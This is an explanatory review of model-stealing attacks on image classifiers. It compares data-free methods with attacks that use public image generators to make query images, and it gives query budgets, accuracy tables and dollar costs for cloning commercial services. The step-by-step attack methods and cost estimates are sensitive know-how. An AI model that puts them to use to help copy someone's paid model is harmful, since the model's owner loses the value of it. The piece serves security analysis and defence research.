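# Using public image generators to make training data for attacks on other AI models

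## How a model can be copied through its answers, and why data was the obstacle

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means using a machine-learning model's answers to build a copy of it. The target is usually a model that a company has trained and sells access to online, charging per query. A customer might send in a photograph and get back the label "lorry", without ever seeing the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or the data it was trained on. But the photograph and its label together make a labelled example, which is what people use to train image classifiers. A customer who collects enough of these examples can train a second model to answer the way the first one does.

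Research on copying a model through its answers goes back at least to 2005, though most of it dates from 2016 or later, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences. For image classifiers, the difficulty has usually been getting the pictures. An attacker needs many pictures of roughly the right kind, and may not know what data the owner used. An image generator, which makes pictures from a written prompt, seems to offer a way round this, since anyone can ask one for thousands of pictures of lorries.

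### The three parties

Suppose an attacker wants to copy a bird-identification service. The attacker uses a public image generator to make ten thousand pictures of birds, sends them to the service, and trains a model on the pictures and the service's answers. The attack now involves the generator's provider as well as the attacker and the owner of the bird service.

The provider may never learn that an attack took place. No single prompt is objectionable, and the whole account looks like that of a customer who likes birds. If the attacker runs a downloaded generator, the provider has no account to look at. The loss falls on the owner of the bird service, who has no contract with the provider and so no standing arrangement for finding out who requested all those birds. (The owner does have a contract with the attacker, who signed up as a customer.)

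### Targets, substitutes and labels

The bird service's classifier is the target model. The attacker can only send it inputs and read its answers. The attacker trains a substitute model to behave like the target. Papers also call the substitute a clone, a student, a surrogate or a knockoff; Oliynyk and colleagues collected eleven such names.

The query budget is the number of inputs that the attacker may send to the target. Price limits it, because services charge per query, and so does the risk of discovery. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* that each extra query gives the attacker more feedback but also makes the owner more likely to notice.

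A model can answer with a soft label or a hard label. A soft label gives a score for every class, for instance 0.72 for lorry, 0.25 for car and 0.03 for everything else. A hard label gives only the top class, "lorry". Soft labels are more useful to an attacker because they also show that the target model scores this lorry as somewhat car-like. Most commercial services return only hard labels, according to *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022), so an attack that needs soft labels works against fewer services.

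There are also two ways to score a copy, and it is easy to run them together. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the substitute gives the correct answer. Agreement is the share on which the substitute and the target give the same answer, correct or not. (Some papers call this fidelity, or the consistency rate.)

Suppose the target classifies 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. Substitute A also gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are on photographs that the target classified correctly. The two models therefore differ on 20 photographs, so A has 90% accuracy and 80% agreement with the target. Substitute B gives the same wrong answers as the target on the ten photographs the target got wrong, and makes five more mistakes of its own, so it has 85% accuracy and 95% agreement. A is the better choice for someone who wants a free replacement for the service, but B is better for studying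 the target's weaknesses in private because it shares them.

### How NIST and MITRE classify the attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the current edition dates from March 2025. It sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, or getting confidential information out of it. NIST (2025) puts model extraction, which requires only query access, in the third group. It calls attacks in this group privacy attacks, even when the confidential information is a model rather than a fact about a person.

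According to the taxonomy, Jagielski and colleagues showed theoretically that exact extraction of a model is impossible, and that even a functionally equivalent copy takes a prohibitive amount of computation to obtain. But an attacker may still be well served by a copy that isn't equivalent, such as Substitute B in the example above, which differs from its target on one photograph in twenty.

NIST describes extraction as "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". An attacker who has a substitute model can alter an input until it fools the substitute, then use that input against the target, which is called a transfer attack. The attacker can also try membership inference, working out whether a given example was in the target's training data, or model inversion, reconstructing inputs or typical class examples from a model's answers. NIST classifies fooling a model as an integrity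 attack and the other two as privacy attacks, so an attacker can use one substitute for attacks in both categories.

The other standard reference is *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE, now at version 2026.07. It lists the same act under two entries, according to the attacker's purpose. "Extract AI Model" covers an attacker who wants the copy for its own sake, for example to stop paying per query. "Train Proxy via Replication" covers an attacker who wants to use the copy to prepare something else, and it leads to another entry, "Black-Box Transfer". Both copying entries describe, in nearly the same words, an attacker who repeatedly queries the target, collects its answers and uses them as labels.

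MITRE grades each technique by maturity. It grades "Extract AI Model" as "Realized", meaning the technique has been used in real incidents, and grades membership inference and model inversion only as "Feasible". The "Realized" grade is weak evidence about image classifiers in particular, because the entry also covers generative and agentic systems. Elsewhere, the catalogue describes large campaigns to copy commercial models through resold access, citing a source about language models.

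Neither organisation's definition of extraction depends on where the queries come from, but in the experiments the choice of pictures has determined whether the copy was good or useless.

### Seed sets and public photographs

In 2017, Papernot and colleagues started with a small seed set of images resembling the target's training data and expanded it by making altered versions, which the target then labelled. This method suits an attacker who already has some of the right data. Such images are fairly easy to find if the target classifies holiday photographs, but obtaining them may be the whole difficulty if a company trained the target on its own private images.

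Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz dropped the seed set in *Knockoff Nets* (2019) and queried the target with public photographs from other collections. The photographs need not show what the target was built to recognise, but they do have to suit it in some way. An experiment by Liu, Wen and colleagues in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) helps to show how. Their target was a classifier with 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries. They trained substitutes on its answers to several sets of query images.

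For each set, they also measured how widely the target's answers spread over the ten classes. The measure is the entropy, −Σ α_k ln α_k, where α_k is the average probability that the target gives to class k over the whole set. It is zero when the target assigns every picture to the same class with full confidence, and it reaches its maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30, when all ten classes have equal average probabilities.

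| Query images | Spread of the target's answers | Accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Output of a network that the attacker trained | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 itself | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Real photographs of faces did worse than random noise, so realism alone is not enough for the attacker. Faces are not among the target's ten classes, and the target gave most of them only a few labels. The spread of its answers was 1.05, about what three equally common classes would give. A substitute trained on very few images labelled "aeroplane" has little chance to learn where the target applies that label. CIFAR-100 contains none of the target's classes either, but its pictures are varied enough that the target used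 all ten labels, and the copy came within about four points of the original.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a good copy depends mainly on diversity across classes. Six query sets are limited evidence for this, and they concede that other things matter too, since one rival method did well with images of fairly low diversity. Either way, an attacker using *Knockoff Nets* with the wrong photographs gets a useless copy, and can find out how the target labels a collection only by querying the target with it.

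### Generators trained from scratch

Researchers next developed attacks that use no real pictures, which they call data-free. During the attack, the attacker trains a small network that turns random numbers into images, alongside the substitute. Unlike the image generators described above, this network takes no prompt, and at the start its output is little better than noise.

Two early versions, MAZE and DFME, both from 2021, set the two networks against each other. Write T for the target, S for the substitute, G for the generating network and z for its random input. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, put the common objective as

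min over S, max over G, of ‖T(G(z)) − S(G(z))‖.

Training adjusts the substitute, S, to shrink the gap between its answers and the target's, and adjusts G to produce images that widen that gap. Each round therefore produces images that S still gets wrong, and S is corrected using the target's answers.

The generating network, G, is hard to train because the attacker has to know how the target's scores would change if the image changed slightly, and calculating that normally requires the target's parameters. MAZE and DFME instead estimate it by sending the target both the image and a slightly altered version, then comparing the scores. Even a CIFAR-10 thumbnail consists of 3,072 numbers, so a few of these comparisons give only a rough estimate, and each requires an extra query. The method also depends on soft labels. A tiny change to a picture of a cat shifts the scores a little but hardly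 ever changes the top answer, so with hard labels there is usually no difference to measure.

Sanyal and colleagues report that both attacks needed around 20 million queries. Their own attack, DFMS, avoids the probing by using the substitute as a stand-in for the target. The attacker knows every parameter of the substitute, so they can calculate exactly how its scores respond without querying the target. This also makes hard labels sufficient. DFMS first trains the generating network on unrelated pictures, or on computer-drawn shapes against plain backgrounds. Beetham and colleagues fairly object that this is no longer strictly data-free, though the distinction matters little to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, DFMS used 8 million queries, plus 100,000 for setup, compared with 4 billion for an earlier hard-label method.

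Beetham and colleagues avoided the probing in another way, by using two substitutes. If the substitutes give different answers to an image, at least one of them must differ from the target. The attacker can therefore train the generating network to produce images on which they disagree, without using the target in that step. DisGuide, another 2023 method, also relies on disagreement between copies.

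These attacks can produce good copies. When Liu and colleagues ran them against the CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 million queries each, DFME reached 86.9% accuracy and 89.3% agreement, and the soft-label version of DFMS reached 89.6% and 92.6%. Agreement is higher than accuracy in both cases, as one would expect of a copy that has picked up some of its target's errors. But with a different network design for the substitute, DFME reached only 69.9% accuracy and 67.7% agreement.

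### Why they need so many queries

At an illustrative price of one dollar per thousand queries, 20 million queries cost $20,000. That buys a slightly worse version of a ten-class thumbnail classifier whose 50,000 training images anyone can download for free. Probing accounts for only part of the query count. Liu and colleagues' own attack does no probing, and they still gave it 20 million queries on CIFAR-10. Every image the generating network makes to train the substitute needs a label, and only the target can supply one.

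Many of those labels do little to improve the substitute. Pei and colleagues attribute this to a common way of training the generating network, which rewards images that the substitute classifies with confidence. The target usually gives such images the same label, so they don't correct the substitute. Pei and colleagues instead aim for images near the substitute's decision boundary, where it is nearly undecided between classes. They also reuse labels. If the target and substitute agree on an image, the attacker can flip or rotate it and keep the label without querying the target again.

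The deeper cause is probably that the generating network starts out untrained and uses up queries as it learns to make images. Its early output is close to noise, which is poor training data for all but easy tasks. Using pure noise, Liu and colleagues trained substitutes that reached 80.8% accuracy on house numbers with 2 million queries, but only 32.8% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. An attacker whose budget runs out early has spent most of it training the generator and is left with a poor copy of the target model.

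The experiments fit this. All the attacks that Liu and colleagues compared got worse as the query budget shrank, and the gains flattened out only above about 10 million queries. Pei and colleagues tried DFME with 250,000 queries against a classifier of handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in the field, and used the resulting substitute for transfer attacks. The altered images fooled the target between 14% and 27% of the time, depending on the method used to alter them. This measures the copy's quality only indirectly, but it doesn't suggest a good copy. Query budgets have come down since DFME, and the same comparison includes methods that use only 20,000 queries on digits. More classes make the problem harder, because the generating network then has to produce images for, say, a hundred labels instead of ten.

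### What an image generator brings

The developer of a text-to-image generator has already trained it and paid for the training. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives. To train one, the developer adds varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures and trains a neural network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, giving it the user's prompt in place of a caption and removing some of the estimated noise each time. After a few dozen steps, or fewer in the faster models, the result is a picture that fits the prompt.

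Because the starting noise is random, an attacker can make any number of different pictures from one prompt. The prompt also steers the content, so an attacker who knows the names of the target's classes can request equal numbers of pictures for each class, an even spread that the generating networks had to search for. None of this requires querying the target. It is less clear whether the pictures vary enough within each class. Many systems exaggerate the prompt's influence at each step, which makes the pictures fit the prompt better but also makes them more alike. Shi and others have measured how much such pictures save an attacker.

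People can use an image generator through a hosted service or by downloading open weights. A hosted service runs the generator on the provider's computers and sends the user a picture for each prompt, so the provider can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with a suitable computer can download them and run the generator privately. The developer then can't see the prompts or pictures, and can't recall copies already downloaded. Measures that work only inside hosted services therefore don't stop an attacker who uses open weights.

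## The case that image generators make copying a model cheap

A public image generator can already draw a lorry, and anyone can get the picture for a few cents or less. An attacker who uses such a generator doesn't need to make millions of queries to train a generating network, which on this view removes the main expense of data-free extraction.

The argument runs like this. People post and caption pictures of most everyday things, so a generator trained on those pictures can draw most everyday classes when given their names. The attacker usually knows the names, because a service has to tell its customers what its labels mean. A prompt such as "a photo of a church" breaks no content rule. And nearly every picture that comes back shows something the target was trained to recognise, so few queries go to waste on noise. The pictures needn't be as good as photographs. They only have to beat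 the early output of an untrained network, which is a low bar, and the attacker can keep them for the next target with the same classes. (Some would add that generators improve every year, so the attack should improve too, with no effort from the attacker. That part turns out to be doubtful.)

### Making a few labels go further

Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, say they were the first to use diffusion models for model extraction. They tested how good a copy an attacker could make with very few queries, in some experiments just one per class. For CIFAR-10, they generated 5,000 images of each class using two almost identical prompts ("An image of a dog" and "A photo of a dog"). In each of up to three rounds, they chose some images for the target to label and inferred labels for the rest.

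The attacker chooses images using the substitute, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images should have embeddings that are close together. The attacker averages the embeddings for each class and favours images that lie near one of these averages. An image at distance Δ from the nearest average gets the selection weight exp(−Δ/2σ²), where σ is a constant that sets how fast the weight falls with distance. This makes the attacker less likely to query the target with odd-looking pictures, which the target is more likely to mislabel. Taking equal numbers of images from each class keeps some variety.

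The target labels the chosen images, and the attacker trains the substitute on those labels. For each remaining image, the attacker finds the five labelled images with the closest embeddings and averages their soft labels, giving nearer neighbours more weight. With hard labels, the attacker uses the most common label among the five. The substitute then trains on all the images, including those the target never labelled.

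The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with soft labels, averaged over five runs. Hondru and Ionescu call the measure accuracy, but it measures the copy's agreement with the target's answers.

| Queries per class | Total queries | Agreement, labelled images only | Agreement, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 40 | 27.7% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 160 | 36.3% | 46.0% |
| 128 | 1,280 | 46.6% | 49.3% |
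| 1,024 | 10,240 | 55.5% | 56.2% |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 66.3% | 67.8% |

Choosing and inferring add 13 points with 40 queries but less than two with 40,960, because by then hardly any images are left to infer labels for. (Hondru and Ionescu set aside 15% of the images for validation, leaving 4,250 per class.) The top row beats guessing, which would score about 10%, and 40.9% agreement is impressive for 40 queries. But even after 40,960 queries, the copy differs from the target on a third of images, which makes it a poor replacement. The substitute was a small, old-fashioned network, which probably held the figures down.

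They also tested their method on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, with 1,000 generated images and up to 800 queries per dish. It beat both rivals by wide margins, with soft and hard labels and with both network designs they tried, though they published these results only as curves. The rivals were Black-Box Ripper, an earlier attack that uses a different kind of generating network, and *Knockoff Nets*, which queries the target with public photographs.

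Real photographs were more competitive on CIFAR-10. Hondru and Ionescu made two sets of images with two different generators, and *Knockoff Nets*, which uses real photographs of other things, outperformed one of the sets between 32 and 1,024 queries per class. Whether generated images worked better therefore depended on the generator, even at small query budgets.

### Training first and querying afterwards

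In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler procedure and get much better copies. They make 200,000 images for each dataset from prompts of the form "a photo of a tench" and shrink them to the target's input size. They pre-train the substitute on these images, using the class name in each prompt as the label. This pre-training doesn't involve the target.

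The attacker queries the target only after these steps. Shi and colleagues pick a subset of the images, with equal numbers from each class, and send each one to the target once. They then continue training the substitute, treating the target's answers as correct. They don't query the target again or train an image generator. With 5,000 queries, this last stage took ten minutes on one graphics processor.

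They tested seven datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four ten-class subsets of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy, hard labels | Copy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.3% | 70.0% | 83.9% |
| ImageFruit | 130 | 78.5% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
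| ImageYellow | 50 | 90.8% | 64.1% | 82.4% |
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.5% | 73.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.6% | 46.0% | 58.5% |

(One sentence of the paper puts the CIFAR-10 figure for 5,000 queries at 87%, but its tables give 81.5% or 81.8%.)

The hard-label column matters more in practice because most commercial services return hard labels. In that column, the copy is 12 points worse than the target on CIFAR-10 and 19 points worse on CIFAR-100. With soft labels, the gaps shrink to about five and eight points. More queries help a little. With 200,000 hard labels, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 87.9%.

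The attack also seems robust. Shi and colleagues tried five network designs for the CIFAR-10 substitute, and all five scored between 80.4% and 84.4%. DFME, by contrast, lost 17 points when Liu and colleagues changed its substitute's design. The difference makes sense because pictures made in advance stay the same throughout the attack, whereas a generating network trained alongside the substitute keeps changing the pictures it produces. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports that those changes can make the substitute's accuracy swing up and down during an attack.

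These figures measure the substitute's accuracy, though, not its agreement with the target model. The ImageSquawk result is suspicious because 30 queries give only three labelled pictures per class, which can't have taught the substitute much. Pre-training must account for nearly all of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues report 80.6% accuracy before the first query, against 47.9% for a copy that had the queries but no pre-training. An attacker who only wants a working classifier can therefore spend even less on queries.

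### A race over the wrong distance

Shi and colleagues also ran five older attacks with the same query budgets. With hard labels, the best of them scored 12.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The best scores were 1.3% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, and 0.65% on Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.5%.

We can learn little about the older attacks from those large margins, because the comparison allowed so few queries. Liu and colleagues gave DFME 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, 4,000 times as many as Shi and colleagues allowed. After 5,000 queries the generating networks had barely begun to learn, and the examples of their pictures that Shi and colleagues print look like noise. The comparison does show that the older attacks, which nobody had designed for so few queries, are useless to someone limited to 5,000.

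In a second, fairer comparison, Shi and colleagues kept their own CIFAR-10 budget at 5,000 queries and gave the older attacks 500,000, a hundred times as many. Their copy still led the best rival by 32.3 points, which would put the rival at about 49%. On ImageNette the lead was 21.4 points. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet they report leads of 30.1 and 24.4 points, and again say the rivals had a hundred times their budget. But elsewhere they give the rivals' budget as 2 million queries, which is only 13 times their own on CIFAR-100 and ten times on Tiny-ImageNet.

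Even 500,000 queries is a fortieth of what Liu and colleagues used. Both papers report soft-label results for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 93% or 94% accuracy. DFME reached 86.9% with 20 million queries, and the soft-label version of DFMS reached 89.6%. Shi and colleagues reached 88.8% with 5,000. The set-ups differ in many details, so a difference of a point or two in accuracy is weak evidence either way, but those details can't explain a 4,000-fold difference in queries. I think this settles the narrow question of whether image generators cut the number of queries.

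Shi and colleagues' extraction experiments lack a comparison with public photographs. They left out *Knockoff Nets*, although they compared their transfer attack with it. Using photographs also spares the attacker from training a generating network, and Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-100 pictures to make an 88.8% copy of their CIFAR-10 target. Since the photographs are free, an attacker deciding whether to use an image generator would want to know how the two methods compare.

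### Attacks with better prompts and better searches

Two later papers do make the comparison, but in their own set-ups instead of repeating the experiment by Shi and colleagues. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) is the more informative. It targets models that an owner has built by adapting a large public vision model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. This is a common and inexpensive way to make a specialised classifier, but it also helps the attacker, who can download the same public model and then has to imitate only the extra part.

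Wang and colleagues have a language model write prompts that vary the background, pose, lighting and style for each class, instead of using a single stock phrase. A fast generator then makes each image in four steps. The basic version of the attack sends 10,000 of these images to the target model and trains the copy on its answers.

A more elaborate version tries to avoid querying the target about pictures whose labels the attacker can guess. The attacker first trains a rough substitute model on ten pictures per class, labelled from their prompts. In each round, the attacker generates 1.5 times as many pictures as the round's query allowance and runs them through the substitute. If the substitute's prediction matches the prompt with at least 95% confidence, the attacker accepts that label without querying the target. The attacker sends the target the pictures on which the substitute is least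 confident. During training, the attacker also gradually blends each label with the substitute's predictions, so that a wrong label does less damage.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran three attacks that draw their queries from 3 million captioned web photographs. The table shows the accuracy of the best generated-image copy and the best photograph-based copy, each made with 10,000 queries. "Same base" means the attacker started from the same public model as the owner.

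| Target's classes | Target | Generated, same base | Photographs, same base | Generated, other base | Photographs, other base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 88.1% | 75.4% | 72.3% | 50.1% | 17.6% |
| 256 kinds of object | 94.5% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 65.0% | 48.2% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 55.9% |
| 101 dishes | 91.1% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 44.5% | 40.6% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 98.7% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 61.2% | 48.3% |

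The best copy, of the indoor-scene classifier, reached 96.6% of the target's accuracy. In that test the copy and the target started from the same public model, although the paper's abstract can give the impression that the result held across different ones. When they started from different models, no copy exceeded 76% of the target's accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know which public model the owner started from therefore gets a much worse copy for the same money.

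The photographs do better than the cheapness argument would suggest. When the attacker has the right base, generated pictures beat them clearly only on flowers, and lose on food. With the wrong base the generated pictures win everywhere, by a wide margin for birds. That is a real advantage, and it comes without searching through 3 million photographs, but it isn't the difference between a working attack and a hopeless one. (DFME, on the same 10,000 queries, was hopeless. It never got above 3%.)

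In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) search a generator's inputs for those that produce pictures on which the target's scores are most evenly spread across the classes. When they find such a picture, they generate many slight variations of it and have the target label those too. Like Pei and colleagues, they want pictures near a decision boundary.

On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the image-generator attack reached 41.5% agreement after 2,000 queries, against 35.4% for *Knockoff Nets* and 25.1% for DFME. By 100,000 queries, DFME had overtaken it, with 85.2% against 83.1%. The attack led on all five datasets at 2,000 queries, but at 100,000 at least one rival beat it on each dataset except CIFAR-100. If this is right, an image generator mostly helps an attacker who can make only a few queries, since other methods reach about the same agreement with many.

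I put only moderate weight on these numbers. Hard labels don't include scores that could be evenly spread, so it is unclear what guided the search in the hard-label experiments. DFME also does far better here with 2,000 queries than it did in Shi and colleagues' experiments with 5,000.

### Newer generators can be worse

One study gives reason to doubt that the attack will improve as generators do. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) had generators released between 2022 and 2025 each make 100,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to do worse. The same happened with models trained to find objects in a picture and mark where they are. On a standard measure of that skill, which runs from 0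 to 100, a model trained on real photographs scored 20.2, one trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) scored 11.9, and one trained on pictures from Qwen-Image (2025) scored 3.1.

Newer generators follow prompts more faithfully and produce more attractive pictures, but when given only a class name, they tend to produce much the same picture every time. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this by the proportion of real photographs that resembled a generated picture, which was low for the generators that did badly. The generated pictures also had errors in fine texture that classifiers detect but people rarely notice.

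These experiments didn't use a target model, so they are most relevant to the pre-training that Shi and colleagues rely on. Still, a target's labels can't make the pictures more varied. Detailed captions helped a great deal, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues got theirs by describing real photographs from the training set, which an attacker generally won't have. An attacker could realistically use prompts written by a language model instead, as Wang and colleagues did. With those prompts, the basic attack's copy of the indoor-scene classifier scored 82.4%, compared with 74.7% without the language model. So an attacker using a current generator needs somewhat more than class names, but the extra work is easy to automate.

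### The attacker's bill

Suppose the attacker wants 200,000 pictures, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. Google's current generator, Nano Banana 2.1, costs $0.0336 for a picture of about one megapixel, or half that in batches. *Welcome to the forest*, a guide from the developer Black Forest Labs, lists a smaller generator, FLUX.2 klein 4B, from $0.014 a picture. Its weights are open and it runs on consumer graphics processors, so other companies can host it. Cloudflare's *flux-2-klein-4b* page lists a price of $0.000287 for each output tile of 512 by 512 pixels, the size Shi and colleagues generated before shrinking.

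An attacker can also rent a processor and run the open weights directly. According to the University of Florida's *FLUX.2 klein* page, the generator takes less than a second per picture. At one second each, 200,000 pictures would take about 56 hours and cost about $110, assuming a rent of $2 an hour.

| Source of the pictures | Price per picture | 200,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Google, standard | $0.0336 | $6,720 |
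| Google, in batches | $0.0168 | $3,360 |
| Black Forest Labs | $0.014 | $2,800 |
| Rented processor, open weights | about $0.0006 | about $110 |
| Cloudflare, open weights | $0.000287 | $57 |

The attacker also has to pay for queries to the target. At the illustrative price of one dollar per thousand queries, the CIFAR-10 attack costs $5, the CIFAR-100 attack $150 and the Tiny-ImageNet attack $200. That price isn't unreasonably low, since Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model that can label pictures. If a picture takes up a thousand tokens, that comes to 30 cents per thousand pictures.

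The CIFAR-10 attack costs about $62 with the cheapest images and $6,725 with the most expensive, compared with $20,000 for DFME. With the most expensive images, the attack still costs about a third as much as DFME, and nearly all the money goes to the image provider. An image from Google costs over thirty times as much as having the target model label it, while an image from an open-weights generator costs less than its label. The attack is therefore cheap in large part because some developers give their generators away.

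The cost also depends on the number of pictures. The basic attack by Wang and colleagues uses one picture per query, so its 10,000 pictures would cost $336 at Google's standard price or about $3 at Cloudflare's, and the queries would add $10. That is cheap for a copy with 96% of the indoor-scene classifier's accuracy, provided the attacker has guessed the right base model.

This figure excludes the attacker's time, the processor time for training, and some real photographs for testing. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that a classifier can be almost perfect on generated pictures and still be wrong about nearly every real one, if the real pictures fall outside the range that the generated ones cover. They deliberately built such a classifier, with an error rate of up to 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real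 ones. Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those that did well on generated pictures usually did well on real ones too, but an attacker can't be sure without testing on real photographs. A thousand labelled photographs would be enough to measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points, and labelled photographs of churches or lorries cost almost nothing.

Copying a model with an image generator can fairly be called cheap when the classes are everyday things with ordinary names, the attacker uses open weights, and a copy between a few and twenty points worse than the target is good enough. The saving is enormous compared with the older data-free attacks, but much smaller, and sometimes zero, compared with querying the target with public photographs.

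The method also saves money on copying models that were already cheap to obtain. Anyone who wants a classifier for lorries and cats can download one, or train one on free photographs, without querying a target model. The saving would be far larger against a service that charged a dollar per query, where 5,000 labels would cost $5,000 and 20 million would cost $20 million. But a service that can charge that much probably recognises something that few people photograph and caption, so an image generator may not be able to depict it.

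## Copying specialised models when class names are not enough

EuroSAT is a public collection of 27,000 satellite pictures in ten classes of land use, one of which is "River". If an attacker asks an image generator for a photo of a river, the picture will probably show water and trees seen from the bank. The rivers in EuroSAT are all seen from above, usually as a band running through fields. An attacker who sends riverbank photos to a classifier trained on EuroSAT will therefore learn little about how it labels the satellite pictures its customers send.

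Other class names give the generator even less information. "Diabetic retinopathy 3" is a grade of eye disease that few captions mention, and a manufacturer may label production faults with codes that mean nothing outside the factory.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealix*, describe an attack that needs one real picture of each class but no class names or skill at writing prompts. They argue that this requirement is realistic because the likely attacker is a competitor, who would have some data but not enough to train a good model.

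### Refining prompts with the target's answers

Stealix uses a public image generator and a public vision-language model, which can measure how well text matches a picture. For the river class, the attacker starts with the one real satellite picture and has a program search for words that match it closely. The generator makes ten pictures from those words, and the target labels them. The program then looks for new words that match the pictures labelled as rivers and don't match the others. It repeats this until the query budget runs out, mixing and varying its example pictures so that each class gets many different prompts.

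The program ranks prompts by a score called prompt consistency. Write x₁ to x_M for the M pictures made from a prompt, c for the intended class and T for the target. The score is

PC = (1/M) Σ 1[T(x_i) = c],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the target's top answer for picture i is c, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target labels seven of the ten pictures "River", two "Highway" and one "SeaLake". The prompt then scores 7/10, or 0.7. Only top answers enter the formula, so the search works just as well against a service that returns hard labels.

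Ten pictures give only a rough score. If the target would label 70% of a prompt's pictures as rivers in the long run, about 15% of batches will still score 0.5 or less. Even when a batch scores low, all ten pictures and their labels go into the copy's training data, so the queries aren't wasted. A budget of 500 queries per class allows 50 batches.

One example shows the search correcting itself. The real picture for the class "person" happened to include a prominent dog. The first prompt contained the words "beagle" and "collie", the generator duly made dogs, and the prompt scored 0. With one of those dogs as a counterexample, the program found a prompt without the dog words, which scored 1. (Neither prompt was readable English. The prompts for satellite pictures were no better, though some contained recognisable hints, such as "jungle" for forest and "bahamas" for water.)

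Zhuang and colleagues also checked whether prompts with higher scores produce pictures more similar to the target's real training pictures, which is what the attacker wants. They measured the distance between the generated and real pictures in the target's internal representation. Prompts with higher scores tended to give smaller distances, with rank correlations from −0.63 on EuroSAT to −0.88 on DomainNet, where −1 would be perfect. The score doesn't measure variety, so ten nearly identical pictures of a river would score 1.0.

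### What 500 queries per class can buy

The table gives the accuracy of copies made from hard labels. Every method had 500 queries per class except DFME, which had 2 million per class. PASCAL VOC contains photographs in twenty everyday classes. DomainNet mixes photographs with paintings, sketches and other styles, and the experiment used ten of its classes. Real Guidance prompts the generator with "a photo of a" and the class name, while DA-Fusion learns a prompt from the one real picture without using the target's answers.

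| Method | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| Copy from the target's own training pictures | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| DA-Fusion | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Real Guidance | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| Hondru and Ionescu's method | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
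| *Knockoff Nets* | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| DFME | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |

Stealix beats every rival attack on all four datasets, and it does so cheaply. The EuroSAT attack took 5,000 queries and about six hours on one machine. But its copies are poor. The EuroSAT copy is wrong about a third of the time, whereas the target is wrong less than 2% of the time, and nobody could sell the copy as a substitute. (The CIFAR-10 figure is also far below the 81.5% that Shi and colleagues reported for as many queries, after pre-training on 200,000 pictures.)

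On satellite pictures, most of the full method's gain over class names came from having one real picture per class rather than from the target's answers. Zhuang and colleagues ran a version that fitted prompts to the real picture and ignored the answers when choosing words. On EuroSAT, class names gave 51.2%, this version gave 60.1%, and the full method gave 65.9%. On CIFAR-10, the same three approaches gave 27.4%, 33.8% and 49.6%, so most of the gain came from using the answers. Class names already describe CIFAR-10 pictures well, and the full method seems to add variety. By one measure, its pictures covered the range of 76% of the real CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 40% for class names.

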